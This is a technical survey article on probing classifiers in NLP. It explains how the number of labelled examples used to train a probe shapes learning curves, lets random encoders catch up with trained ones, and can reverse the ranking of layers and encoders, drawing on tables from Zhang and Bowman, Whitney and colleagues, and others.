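# Probe training-set size and learning curves in comparisons of neural representations

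## Probes, learning curves and what a comparison claims

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a neural network to find out whether those states encode some property of the input. Most of the work comes from natural language processing, where the property is usually linguistic, such as a word's part of speech or the tense of a sentence. Researchers use probe scores to compare different networks, different layers of one network, and trained networks with untrained ones. But the score also depends on the number of labelled examples used to train the probe, written n, and changing n can even change which of two networks scores higher.

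### From a sentence to a score

The encoder is the network under study, and it processes a sentence in layers. The lowest layer assigns each word a vector (a list of numbers), and each higher layer computes a new vector for the word from the layer below, usually including information from the surrounding words. A word's representation at a layer is the vector that layer assigns to it. Some encoders produce one vector for the whole sentence, which is also a representation. BERT-base, a 2018 Google model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. ELMo, a slightly older model that is common in the probing literature, has a layer 0 that processes each word in isolation and two layers above it that also use the rest of the sentence.

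*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) gives the example sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand." Human annotators have tagged "brand" as NN, a noun. A researcher runs the sentence through the encoder and keeps the vector for "brand" from one layer. The probe takes that vector and outputs a probability for each of the 48 tags in the dataset. The simplest probe does this with a table of weights, one row per tag. For BERT-base's vectors, that table has 36,912 numbers to set. Before training, the probe may give NN a probability of 2 percent. Training adjusts the weights to raise that probability, then moves on to the next labelled word. The encoder's own weights stay fixed throughout.

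The researcher then runs the probe on held-out sentences, which were not used in training. The probe's accuracy is the percentage of cases in which its most probable tag matches the annotators' tag. Tenney and colleagues used a somewhat larger probe and a related measure, F1, which also has a maximum of 100, and ELMo scored 96.7.

### What researchers infer from a higher score

When a probe for part of speech scores 97 on representation A and 94 on representation B, researchers usually conclude that A encodes part of speech better or makes it easier to extract. Tenney and colleagues reasoned this way when ELMo and OpenAI's first GPT model beat the translation-trained encoder CoVe by 6.3 points on average. They took the gap to mean that the details of sentence structure are easier to recover from ELMo's and GPT's vectors.

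In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov lists terms that researchers use for what a good score indicates, such as quality, readability and extractability. Researchers often use these terms without defining them precisely. They read a low score as a sign that the property is absent or present in an unusable form. Belinkov also points out that a high score doesn't show whether the encoder uses the property in its own task, since the probe is a separate classifier trained later.

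Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* states the claim more carefully: the representation has features that predict the property, and a particular family of probes, trained in a particular manner on a particular dataset, can use those features to predict the property on unseen examples better than a baseline does. Training-set size is part of what "particular dataset" specifies, but it tends to be left out when the claim is shortened to layer 1 "encodes part of speech better" than layer 2.

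The baseline is needed because a probe can learn much of the task itself. If an encoder preserved everything in the sentence, a powerful enough probe could learn from its vectors anything it could learn from the sentence. Stanford NLP compares this to a camera. A network can learn to classify images from a camera's photographs, but nobody would say that the camera had learned to classify them. Even a real difference between two layers can have an uninteresting cause. Several studies found that probes do better on ELMo's layer 1 than on its layer 2, and in Stanford NLP's part-of-speech test the gap was 0.6 points. Layer 1 may represent parts of speech better, but it is also closer to the input, so it may just be easier to identify the word from its vectors, which alone helps a lot with tagging.

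The word-majority baseline measures how well tags can be predicted from the word alone. It gives each word the tag that word had most often in the probe's training set. Words that never occurred there get a fallback, such as the most common tag overall. The baseline uses no encoder, so it tags "brand" as a noun every time, even in "they brand the cattle". If a representation cannot beat this baseline, the result is no evidence that it encodes more than a dictionary would supply. The baseline improves with n, because more labelled text means fewer missing words and more reliable counts. Tenney and colleagues ran a similar baseline by training their probe on ELMo's layer 0 alone, and got 90.4. The full model got 96.7, so most of its score was available from the word alone.

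A random encoder has the same architecture as the trained one, but its weights are random. The two also share a vector length and a probe, so a gap between their scores should reflect what the trained encoder learned in training. Few random encoders are random throughout, however. Tenney and colleagues replaced every weight above ELMo's layer 0 with random matrices but kept the trained layer 0. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, fed trained word vectors into untrained networks. Both comparisons isolate the part of the encoder that combines words, and random encoders of this kind score higher than readers might expect from the name.

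### The learning curve

Accuracy measures only whether the probe's first choice was right. Cross-entropy loss also measures how much probability the probe gave to the correct label. If that probability is p, the loss on the example is −log₂ p bits. For "brand", whose correct tag is NN, the loss is 1 bit if the probe gives NN a probability of one half, 2 bits at one quarter, and 0.15 bits at 0.9. A probe with no information about the labels, which spreads its probability evenly over all K of them, has a loss of log₂ K bits per word, or about 5.6 bits for 48 tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) explains that the summed loss is the length, in bits, of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations and the same probe.

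The learning curve plots this loss against n. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, call it the loss-data curve and define its height as an expected value:

L(n) = E[ −log₂ p̂ₙ(y | r) ]

Here r is the representation of a fresh example, y is its correct label, and p̂ₙ is the probe trained on n randomly drawn examples. The average is over both fresh examples and draws of the training set, so that one lucky sample does not distort the curve. In practice, researchers train probes at a handful of sizes and estimate L(n) on held-out data. Whitney and colleagues used four resampled training sets at each size in their part-of-speech experiment. The curve depends on how the probe is trained as well as on the representation, so a different probe architecture or stopping rule would give a different curve for the same vectors.

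Learning curves usually fall steeply and then level off, and two curves can cross. Whitney and colleagues compared ELMo's layers and found that with 461 training examples, layer 0 had a lower loss than layer 2, 0.75 against 0.87. With 474,838 examples, layer 2 had the lower loss, 0.09 against 0.17. (These losses are in nats, which use natural logarithms; a nat is about 1.44 bits.) A likely reason is that a layer-0 vector depends only on the word itself. The probe quickly learns the usual tags of common words, but it can't distinguish "brand" the noun from "brand" the verb, however many examples it is trained on.

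Whitney and colleagues also built an artificial case in which the point where the learning curves cross can be calculated exactly. Each input is a string of d random bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd or even. One representation is a single bit, a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α. The other is the raw string. With d = 100 and α = 0.1, a probe on the noisy copy reaches 90 percent accuracy almost at once, and its loss stays at 0.47 bits. A probe on the raw string does no better than chance, with a loss of 1 bit, while the training-set size n is well below 100. Once the training set contains 100 linearly independent strings, a probe that can solve linear equations recovers the positions exactly and its loss drops to zero. So the noisy copy gives a much lower loss than the raw string at n = 20 but a much higher one at n = 200.

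Both representations are the same at the two sizes, so n is a confound in the sense that it changes the score without changing any vector. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, describe training-set size as a mere design choice that doesn't affect the linguistic content of the representations, yet they found that the ranking of encoders varied with such choices. Strictly, a confound must differ between the things compared, as n does when a reader compares scores from different papers. Within a single experiment, both representations normally get the same n, but the gap between their scores, and even its sign, may hold only for that n.

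### Where n comes from

Probing studies usually train on all of a dataset rather than choosing n to suit the comparison. SentEval, a widely used toolkit for evaluating sentence representations, supplies 100,000 training sentences for each of its ten probing tasks, with 10,000 more for development and 10,000 for testing. Conneau and colleagues, who designed the tasks, wanted enough training data for probes with many parameters, in case the encoder stored a property in a form that a simple probe would miss. This is a reason for a large n, but not for 100,000 in particular. Later suites for other languages have fewer training examples because labelled text was scarce. Eger and colleagues list one with 75,000 per task and another with 7,000.

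Tenney and colleagues assembled their edge-probing suite from existing annotated corpora, and n varies from task to task. The table gives the number of training targets (individual items to label) and ELMo's F1 score for each task.

| Task | Training targets | Layer 0 alone | Full ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.1 million | 90.4 | 96.7 |
| Constituents (type of phrase) | 1.9 million | 69.1 | 84.6 |
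| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 599,000 | 74.1 | 90.1 |
| Coreference, OntoNotes corpus | 248,000 | 75.3 | 84.0 |
| Dependencies (grammatical links) | 204,000 | 80.4 | 93.9 |
| Named entities | 128,000 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Semantic proto-roles, set 1 (e.g. awareness) | 7,600 | 80.1 | 84.8 |
| Relation classification | 6,900 | 55.7 | 77.8 |
| Semantic proto-roles, set 2 | 4,900 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
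| Coreference, Winograd sentences | 1,800 | 54.3 | 53.5 |

Part-of-speech tagging has about 300 times as many targets as relation classification, partly because every word in a sentence is a part-of-speech target, while a relation example takes up a whole sentence. Counted in sentences, the ratio is about 17 (116,000 to 6,900).

The uneven sizes limit what one can conclude from the suite. Tenney and colleagues report that context helps more on syntactic tasks than on semantic ones. But the syntactic tasks are also large, and the proto-role and Winograd tasks, where ELMo gains little or nothing over its layer 0, are among the smallest. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the biggest gain in the table, 22 points, is on relation classification, which has only 6,900 targets. Still, with one score per task, we cannot tell how much of the pattern is due to size.

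The probe's training-set size, n, is easy to confuse with the amount of text used to train the encoder, because researchers also plot probe scores against the amount of encoder training and call the result a learning curve. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiment, ELMo had trained on 5.5 billion words of ordinary text, and the probe then trained on 950,028 labelled words, so n is 950,028. Conneau and colleagues plotted probe scores against encoder training, testing their encoders after every pass through the encoder's training data. As training went on, probes got better at predicting which words a sentence contained and worse at predicting its length. Each point on that plot comes from a different set of representations, whereas all the points on L(n) come from the same set. The two quantities also need separate controls. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You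 More than Translation Does*, compared four ways of training an encoder and held the quantity and genre of the training text constant, but a comparison controlled in this way still requires choosing an n for the probe.

Researchers read the curve L(n) in several ways. Most often they take its height at one n, usually the size of the dataset. They can also report the whole curve, which shows where two representations swap rank. The area under the curve, up to a chosen n, summarizes it as a single number, and the online code gives that number in bits. Whitney and colleagues prefer to fix a target loss and measure how much data the probe needs to reach it, or how much loss above the target accumulates along the way. Some researchers consider the limit of unlimited data, where, for a flexible enough probe, the height of the curve depends only on the mutual information between representation and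 label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

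## Why random encoders catch up as the probe gets more data

Zhang and Bowman trained the same kind of probe on three amounts of labelled text, each time comparing trained encoders with a random one. With the least labelled text, the random encoder scored below the word-majority baseline, which uses no encoder. With the most, it came within about 3 points of their best trained encoder at predicting part of speech.

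### The experiment

Their encoders were LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. At each word, an LSTM combines the word's vector with its state from the previous word to compute a new state, which is the word's representation. Most of the encoders were bidirectional, meaning that one LSTM read the sentence left to right, another read it right to left, and the representation joined their two states into a single vector of 1,000 numbers.

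Zhang and Bowman trained encoders on four objectives. The language models predicted the next word, or the previous one when reading backwards. The other encoders each fed a second network that produced a sentence: the German translation for the translation encoders, a neighbouring sentence from the same text for skip-thought, and the input sentence itself for the autoencoders. They trained the encoders on 1 million to 63 million sentences, but used at most 5 million for translation.

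Zhang and Bowman drew the random encoder's weights at random between −0.1 and 0.1 and left them untrained. Its word vectors were random too, unlike those in the random encoders of Tenney and colleagues and of Conneau and colleagues, so its vector for "brand" was no more likely to resemble its vector for "logo" than its vector for "of".

The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Its labelled data consisted of about 50,000 sentences from Wall Street Journal articles, with 45 part-of-speech tags. To vary the training-set size, Zhang and Bowman sampled 10 percent and 1 percent of the training sentences, so the smallest set had at most 500 sentences, or roughly 10,000 words.

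They also probed for a harder property, the supertag from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which specifies which phrases a word combines with and on which side. In "Soon she was running the office", the part-of-speech tag of "running" is VBG, for a verb form ending in -ing, and its supertag is (S\NP)/NP. The "/NP" means that "running" takes a noun phrase to its right ("the office"), the "\NP" means that it takes another to its left ("she"), and the S means that the result is a sentence. In "she was running", which has no object, the part-of-speech tag would still be VBG, but the supertag would be S\NP. There are 1,327 supertags, and a sentence's supertags together leave few possible parses. Supertags are also much harder to predict from the word alone. With all the labelled sentences, the word-majority baseline gets 89.9 percent of part-of-speech tags right but only 71.6 percent of supertags.

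The table compares the first layer of the random encoder with the first layer of the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. All scores are percentages of correct tags.

| Labelled sentences used | Part of speech: language model | Part of speech: random | Part of speech: word-majority | Supertags: language model | Supertags: random | Supertags: word-majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
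| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| 10% | 96.0 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| 100% | 96.7 | 93.7 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 85.4 | 71.6 |

A second random encoder, with newly drawn weights, scored within 1.1 points of the first in all six comparisons and also fell below both baselines at 1 percent.

Training the probe on all of the sentences instead of 1 percent of them added 19 points to the random encoder's part-of-speech score and 2 points to the language model's. Some of that difference is a ceiling effect, since an encoder that starts at 94.8 has little room to improve. Comparing errors partly avoids this problem, and it also shows the random encoder catching up on part of speech. The probe made about five times as many errors with the random encoder as with the language model at 1 percent of the data, and about twice as many at 100 percent. On supertags, the ratio fell only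 from 2.4 to 2.1. The accuracy gap on supertags shrank from 23 points to under 8 mainly because both error rates fell by more than half.

With all the labelled sentences, the random encoder even overtook some trained ones. On part of speech, the first layers of the autoencoders trained on 63 million sentences scored about 80 with 1 percent of the labelled sentences, compared with 74.5 for the random encoder. At 100 percent they scored about 92, nearly 2 points behind the random encoder. On supertags, the first layer of the language model that read only from left to right led the random encoder by 15 points at 1 percent and trailed it by about 1 point at 100 percent. When this model computes its vector for "running", it has not yet read "the office", so the vector cannot contain information about whether an object follows. The random encoder reads in both directions, so its vector carries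 some information about those words even without training.

Zhang and Bowman write that the random encoder dropped below every trained model when the probe was trained on 1 percent of the data. This is true when comparing each encoder's best layer. Among first layers, the one exception is a skip-thought encoder trained on 1 million sentences, which scored 73.2 on part-of-speech tagging.

### Memorising word configurations

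Zhang and Bowman argue that random encoders catch up because random weights preserve the identity of nearby words, and a probe with enough labels can memorise which configurations of words go with which tag.

An untrained LSTM computes each state from the current word and the previous state, using the same random weights every time. The vector for "brand" after "global" therefore differs in a consistent way from the vector for "brand" after "they". Earlier words also affect the vector, but their influence tends to fade with each step. The vector thus contains imprecise information about the word and its neighbours, which a probe can learn to use.

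Suppose the probe's training set contains many examples in which "brand" is tagged as a noun after "the" or "global" and as a verb after "they" or "to". The probe can learn which patterns in the vector go with which tag. Common combinations recur in the test sentences, and the probe tags them correctly because they were in its training set. To do this, it needs only information about which words were present, so the encoder doesn't have to supply any grammatical information.

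Memorising in this way takes a lot of labelled data, because random vectors don't encode that "the" and "a" behave alike. Training on "the brand" helps the probe little with "a brand", so it must learn each combination more or less separately. But a language model tends to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings, since that helps it predict what comes next. A probe trained on those vectors for a few hundred nouns can then recognise other nouns.

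The scores for layer 0, which ignores context, isolate part of this difference. With 1 percent of the sentences, a probe on the random word vectors scored 79.1 on part of speech, and a probe on the language model's word vectors scored 89.7. The second score is 8 points above the word-majority baseline for the same amount of training data, probably because the probe can guess the tag of a word missing from its training set from words with similar vectors. With all the labelled sentences, the two scores were 90.2 and 90.6. By then the probe had seen nearly every common word, so similarity between vectors helped very little.

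This also suggests why the random encoder's first layer did worse at 1 percent than both the word-majority baseline and its own layer 0. In the first layer, a word's vector varies with the words around it. A probe with few examples cannot use that variation to improve its tags, and the variation makes the word itself harder to recognise.

### Predicting the neighbouring words

Zhang and Bowman tested the explanation by training new probes to take one word's vector and identify the word a fixed distance away. In "I love NLP", for example, the probe might receive the vector for "NLP" and have to identify "I", two places earlier. The possible answers were the roughly 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the Wall Street Journal data. The random encoders beat every trained encoder at this task. First layers were better for immediate neighbours, while second layers tended to be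 better for more distant words, especially in the random encoders. This fits the explanation, because the second layer reads vectors that already contain traces of the surrounding words.

The result rules out the explanation that trained encoders do better at tagging only because probes can recover neighbouring words from their vectors. Those words are easiest to recover from the random encoder's vectors, so under that explanation it should have had the highest tagging scores. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the trained encoders capture syntactic features beyond word identity.

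The result is weaker evidence that the tagging probe memorises configurations. It shows that the random vectors contain the necessary information and that a probe trained to extract it can do so, but a probe trained on tags might extract something else. The test also leaves out words that occur more than 1,000 times, such as "the", which are probably among the most useful neighbours for tagging. A more direct test of memorisation would check whether the random encoder's accuracy falls on words or configurations absent from the probe's training data.

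### Random encoders for whole sentences

Random encoders also preserve word identity when they compress a whole sentence into one vector. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, built three kinds of random sentence encoder on top of trained word vectors. The simplest multiplies each word's vector by a random matrix and pools the results, for instance by averaging them. The second is an untrained bidirectional LSTM. The third is an echo state network, a recurrent network with random weights scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades. They trained only a logistic regression classifier on the sentence vectors.

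Across ten standard tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection, the best random encoder scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on a large set of labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train. The comparison with SkipThought somewhat favours the random encoders, because SkipThought used older word vectors.

Wieting and Kiela also ran Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks. In the word-content task, the probe identifies which of 1,000 words occurs in the sentence. The random matrix scored 97.1, InferSent 93.5 and SkipThought 79.9, so here too an untrained encoder kept word identity better than the trained ones. Results differed on tasks that depend on word order. When the probe had to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped, the random matrix scored 49.8, which is chance level, the echo state network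 62.9 and SkipThought 69.4.

The size of the vector also matters. Wieting and Kiela cite Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem that a nonlinear mapping into more dimensions makes it more likely that a linear classifier can separate the classes. When they lengthened the random vectors in steps from 512 to 24,576 dimensions, scores mostly went up, although the longest vectors seemed to cause overfitting on a few tasks. Longer vectors also give the classifier more weights to fit, so Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing encoders only at equal vector length.

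Wieting and Kiela did not vary n, and their probing scores fall at the large-n end of the curve because SentEval's training sets are large. Yet they recommend random projections for small and medium-sized datasets, which seems inconsistent with Zhang and Bowman's results at 1 percent of the probe's training data. The word vectors may explain the difference. Wieting and Kiela used trained vectors, which were already similar for words with similar uses, so the classifier did not have to learn each word from scratch.

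### Removing what the probe can memorise

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) took 17 datasets covering ten tasks, many of them from Tenney and colleagues' suite, and searched for test items that a probe could label from memory. In their example, if the name "Google" occurs in the training set only with the label "organisation", a probe can label it correctly in the test set without any information from the context. They removed such items from the test sets only and measured how far accuracy fell.

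The encoders were BERT and RoBERTa (a later model with a similar design), each in a trained and a fully random version. The table shows results for BERT's top layer and a probe with one hidden layer. The scores before filtering are calculated from the filtered scores and the percentage drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report.

| Task and corpus | Test items removed | BERT, before and after | Random BERT, before and after |
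|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 97% | 97 → 84 | 83 → 49 |
| Named entities, CoNLL 2003 | 87% | 97 → 87 | 85 → 57 |
| Type of grammatical link, Penn Treebank | 62% | 93 → 87 | 65 → 44 |
| Whether a grammatical link exists, Penn Treebank | 68% | 90 → 87 | 82 → 80 |
| Relation classification, SemEval | 3% | 66 → 65 | 26 → 26 |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, filtering lowered scores more for the random encoders than for the trained ones, and in 8 of those the random encoders' relative drop was more than twice as large. On the filtered test sets, the trained encoders clearly outscored the random ones on almost every task. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that similar scores for trained and random encoders result largely from biased test data, and that on datasets this large a description-length measure such as Voita and Titov's may not be needed to tell the encoders apart.

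In this study, however, the random encoders had not caught up even before filtering. On Penn Treebank part-of-speech tagging, random BERT was 14 points behind, and the filter widened the gap to 35. Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM was only 3 points behind on text from the same corpus. The choice of layer may be part of the reason. Ray Choudhury and Kalra used the top layer of a 12-layer network, and twelve rounds of random mixing probably make individual words harder to recover than a single LSTM layer does.

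The filter may also have removed different words than its stated definition implies. By that definition, 97 percent of the Penn Treebank test words occurred in training with only one tag. The word-majority baseline would get nearly all of those right, but it scored only 89.9 in Zhang and Bowman's experiment. That score would make more sense if the filter removed every word that had occurred in training with its correct tag, including words that also had other tags. The remaining 3 percent, about 1,600 words, would then be mostly new words and familiar words with new tags. A random encoder can be expected to do badly on those, because the probe's training data never paired them with their correct tags.

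Even so, the filter provides the best evidence here that random encoders depend on repeated words. It also suggests a link with training-set size, although Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not vary that size within a dataset. The more labelled text a probe trains on, the more test items it will have seen before. Their three part-of-speech datasets have about 205,000, 950,000 and 2.07 million training words, and the share of memorisable test items rises from 90 to 97 to 98 percent. The larger dataset also has the higher share in named entities, coreference and both grammatical-link tasks. The only exception is the pair of small proto-role datasets, where the larger has the lower share. All these datasets are different corpora, so they differ in more than size.

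Two results fit the memorisation account less well. In the task of deciding whether a grammatical link exists, the filter removed 68 percent of the items, but the random encoder's score barely changed. Zhang and Bowman's random encoder also beat the word-majority baseline by 4 points on part of speech and 14 points on supertags. Because the filter is based only on the labelled word or phrase, not its neighbours, the filtering results can explain how a random encoder reaches that baseline but not how it exceeds it. Testing whether memorisation also explains the excess would require removing test words whose combination with their neighbours had occurred in training.

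Another option is to use training and test sets that share no inputs, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) does for tasks that involve short sequences of words. Memorising the training sequences then doesn't help a probe on the test set. The paper's part-of-speech training and test sets still share words, and it notes that a probe can score highly on them even when each word's label is random.

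### Random transformers

It is not yet clear whether the pattern holds for transformers, the kind of network that BERT and most current language models use. Recent studies have probed randomly initialised transformers on text, but with one training-set size per task, so they give only one point on each task's learning curve.

One of these points fits poorly with Zhang and Bowman's results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts how many of 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT score at least as high as the trained model. Its part-of-speech data consist of 500 sentences, close to the size of Zhang and Bowman's 1 percent sample, where the random LSTM was 20 points behind. Yet only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. In a sentiment task with 1,000 sentences, no layer did. The paper attributes much of the part-of-speech result to information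 already available from the word vectors. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so a random transformer may preserve those vectors better than an LSTM does. The probe was also simpler, a logistic regression with no hidden layer, and may have needed fewer examples.

Probes of transformers also seem to memorise individual words. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports probe scores of 0.86 to 0.89 on number-comparison tasks for untrained language models, whereas probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56. No pair of numbers appeared in both the training and test data, but individual numbers did. A probe could therefore learn that 87 is usually the larger number and answer correctly even if the model does not compare the two numbers.

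Outside language, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity with random versions of the same networks, using all the training labels and then 10 percent of them. If Zhang and Bowman's pattern held, the pretrained networks' lead should have grown with fewer labels. It grew by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and in 3 of those 5 the pretrained network was still not ahead. Differences of that size are hard to interpret because two random versions of the same network differed by 0.03 on average.

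## How the order of encoders and layers changes with n

Zhang and Bowman's random encoder passed several trained ones as the probe was trained on more labelled sentences. Two learning curves cross when the probe learns quickly from one representation but levels off at a high loss, and learns slowly from the other but reaches a lower loss. Which representation scores better depends on whether n falls before or after the crossing.

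### Why learning curves cross

Researchers who compare learning algorithms have studied such crossings since the 1970s. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, where logistic regression, the simpler model, did better on small samples and decision trees did better on large ones. Some papers claim that learning curves don't cross, but the researchers who ran this comparison replied that the datasets in one such paper may have been too small to reach the crossing.

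In a probing study the learning algorithm stays the same and the vectors differ. This can have a similar effect, because longer vectors give the probe more weights to fit. Viering and Loog cite a result by Amari and Murata that puts a number on the cost of extra weights. If the probe has the right form for the task and n is large, its expected loss in nats is roughly

L(n) ≈ H + k / (2n)

where k is the number of weights and H is the lowest loss the probe could reach on those vectors. Setting two such curves equal gives the size at which they cross:

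n* = (k_B − k_A) / (2(H_A − H_B))

Suppose representation A has 300 numbers per word and representation B has 768. With 48 tags, a linear probe has 14,448 weights on A and 36,912 on B. If the lowest loss it could reach were 0.20 on A and 0.10 on B, the learning curves would cross at about 112,000 labelled words. If the lowest loss on B were 0.19, they would cross at about 1.1 million. Real probes are often trained with early stopping or a penalty on large weights, so the formula helps explain what moves the crossing but does not reliably predict where it will be.

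The curves cross much more sharply in Whitney and colleagues' parity example, and the whole curve is easy to calculate for strings of 20 bits. As before, the label depends on whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones, and a probe on the noisy copy stays at a loss of 0.47 bits and 90 percent accuracy.

A probe on the raw string must learn which of the 20 positions count. Each labelled string gives an equation with 20 unknowns, one per position, each equal to 1 if the position counts and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a string with ones only in positions 3 and 7 has the label "odd", and so does a string with a one only in position 7. The second string shows that position 7 counts, and subtracting it from the first shows that position 3 doesn't. Random strings have about ten ones each, so no single string is as informative as these, but the same method of subtracting equations, called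 Gaussian elimination, still works.

The training strings also fix the label of every string that the probe can build by combining them. Fifteen independent strings fix the labels of 2¹⁵ of the 2²⁰ possible strings, or 1 in 32. Nineteen fix half of them, and twenty fix them all. For any other string both labels are equally likely, so the loss is 1 bit. Averaging over random training sets, some of which contain redundant strings, gives these values:

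| n | Loss, noisy copy (bits) | Loss, raw string (bits) | Accuracy, noisy copy | Accuracy, raw string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 90% | 50% |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 90% | 52% |
| 19 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 90% | 69% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 90% | 81% |
| 21 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 90% | 89% |
| 22 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 90% | 94% |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 90% | 100% |

The loss curves cross between 19 and 20 examples, and the accuracy curves cross between 21 and 22. So at n = 20 the raw string has the better loss, but the noisy copy still has the better accuracy.

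These figures assume a learner that solves linear equations. A learner that could only memorise whole strings would need about 794,000 examples before its loss on the raw string fell to 0.47 bits. If the label depends on two or more positions, the loss of logistic regression would stay at 1 bit however many examples it had, because no single bit is correlated with the label. So the order of the two representations can reverse at 20 examples, at 794,000 or never, depending on the probe. Whitney and colleagues call the example concocted and use it only to show that a reversal is possible.

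### Layers

The order of layers within a single network can also change with n. Zhang and Bowman's appendix gives the accuracy of every layer at all three training-set sizes. The table shows results for the random encoder and a translation encoder trained on 5 million sentence pairs. The translation encoder uses attention, which lets the network producing the German sentence use the vector of every English word.

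| Encoder and task | Layer | 1% of sentences | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, part of speech | 0 | 79.1 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| | 1 | 74.5 | 90.5 | 93.7 |
| | 2 | 68.7 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Random, supertags | 0 | 59.3 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| | 1 | 60.9 | 77.0 | 85.4 |
| | 2 | 54.4 | 71.8 | 83.5 |
| Translation, supertags | 0 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 71.5 |
| | 1 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 91.6 |
| | 2 | 77.3 | 88.9 | 92.2 |

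On part of speech, the random encoder's layers rank differently at each of the three training-set sizes. With 1 percent of the sentences, layer 0 is best and layer 2 is worst. At 10 percent, layer 1 is best and layer 2 is still worst. At 100 percent, layer 1 is still best, but layer 0 is now worst. From the smallest size to the largest, layer 1 goes from 4.6 points behind layer 0 to 3.5 points ahead, and the encoder with newly drawn random weights shows nearly the same change. Layer 2's lead over layer 0 at 100 percent is much smaller, only 0.3 points for one random encoder and 0.2 for the other.

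On supertags, layer 2 trails layer 0 by 4.9 points with 1 percent of the training sentences but leads by 11.9 points with all of them. Layer 0 does not encode the surrounding words, so even with the full set it only matches the word-majority baseline.

Layer 1 of the random encoder beats layer 2 on both tasks at every training-set size. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern on part of speech in most of their trained encoders. They suggest that it comes partly from the architecture of stacked LSTMs and need not reflect what the encoders learned.

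In the translation encoder, the two upper layers change order as n grows. Layer 2 trails layer 1 by 3.9 points at 1 percent, then leads by 0.7 at 10 percent and 0.6 at 100 percent. A researcher with the full dataset might conclude that the top layer represents sentence structure best, while one with 500 labelled sentences would choose the layer below. In the version trained on 1 million sentence pairs, layer 2 also goes from trailing by 1.9 points to leading by 0.8 and then 0.2. In the encoder trained on 5 million pairs without attention, layer 1 leads throughout, but its lead shrinks from 7.2 points to 1.6. Layer 2 gains on layer 1 in all three encoders as n grows, but the evidence that it overtakes layer 1 is weaker, because its leads are under a point.

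ELMo's layers 0 and 2 also swap places, as described earlier. Whitney and colleagues trained probes on each layer at ten sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and a million words, using Voita and Titov's probe and settings. The reversal is large, since layer 0 had nearly twice the loss of layer 2 with 474,838 examples. Layer 1 had the lowest loss at both n = 461 and n = 474,838, but by only 0.01 nats. Its loss was 0.74 against layer 0's 0.75 at the smaller size, and 0.08 against layer 2's 0.09 at the larger. The description lengths for the same runs imply that layer 0 had lower loss than layer 1 on average over the sizes below 461. Layers 0 and 1 therefore probably also swap places close to n = 461, even though layer 1 leads at both of the sizes compared here.

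### Encoders

The random encoder overtook all eight of Zhang and Bowman's autoencoders, not only those trained on 63 million sentences. The eight were trained with and without attention on four amounts of text. On part of speech, their first layers all beat the random encoder's first layer by 4 to 8 points with 1 percent of the labelled sentences, but lost to it by 0.6 to 2.9 points with 100 percent. The same reversal occurred on supertags. A final gap of 0.6 points in a single comparison would be weak evidence, but a reversal in the same direction for all eight autoencoders on both tasks is hard to attribute to chance.

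The size of the early lead depends on which layers one compares. If one compares each encoder's best layer, the autoencoders' lead at 1 percent shrinks to between 1.7 and 5.1 points. Zhang and Bowman conclude that autoencoders learn some structure that helps when labelled data is scarce, but do not capture rich syntactic features.

They also write that autoencoders beat random encoders with 10 percent of the training data. Their appendix supports this only for supertags, where seven of the eight autoencoders lead, by at most 1.9 points. On part of speech, all eight are already behind at 10 percent, so the curves cross between about 500 and 5,000 labelled sentences.

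Whitney and colleagues found a reversal outside language as well, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compared three representations of each image:

- the raw pixels, 784 numbers in all;
- the last hidden layer, also 784 numbers, of a small network trained to classify the photographs in another collection, CIFAR-10;
- 8 numbers from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress MNIST images and generate them again.

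The probe had two hidden layers of 512 units. It was trained eight times at each of 20 training-set sizes, from 10 to 50,000 images, with a new sample of images and new starting weights each time. A probe that gave each of the ten digits equal probability would have a loss of 2.30 nats.

| Representation | Loss at n = 60 (nats) | Loss at n = 31,936 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR network | 0.88 | 0.05 |
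| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 |

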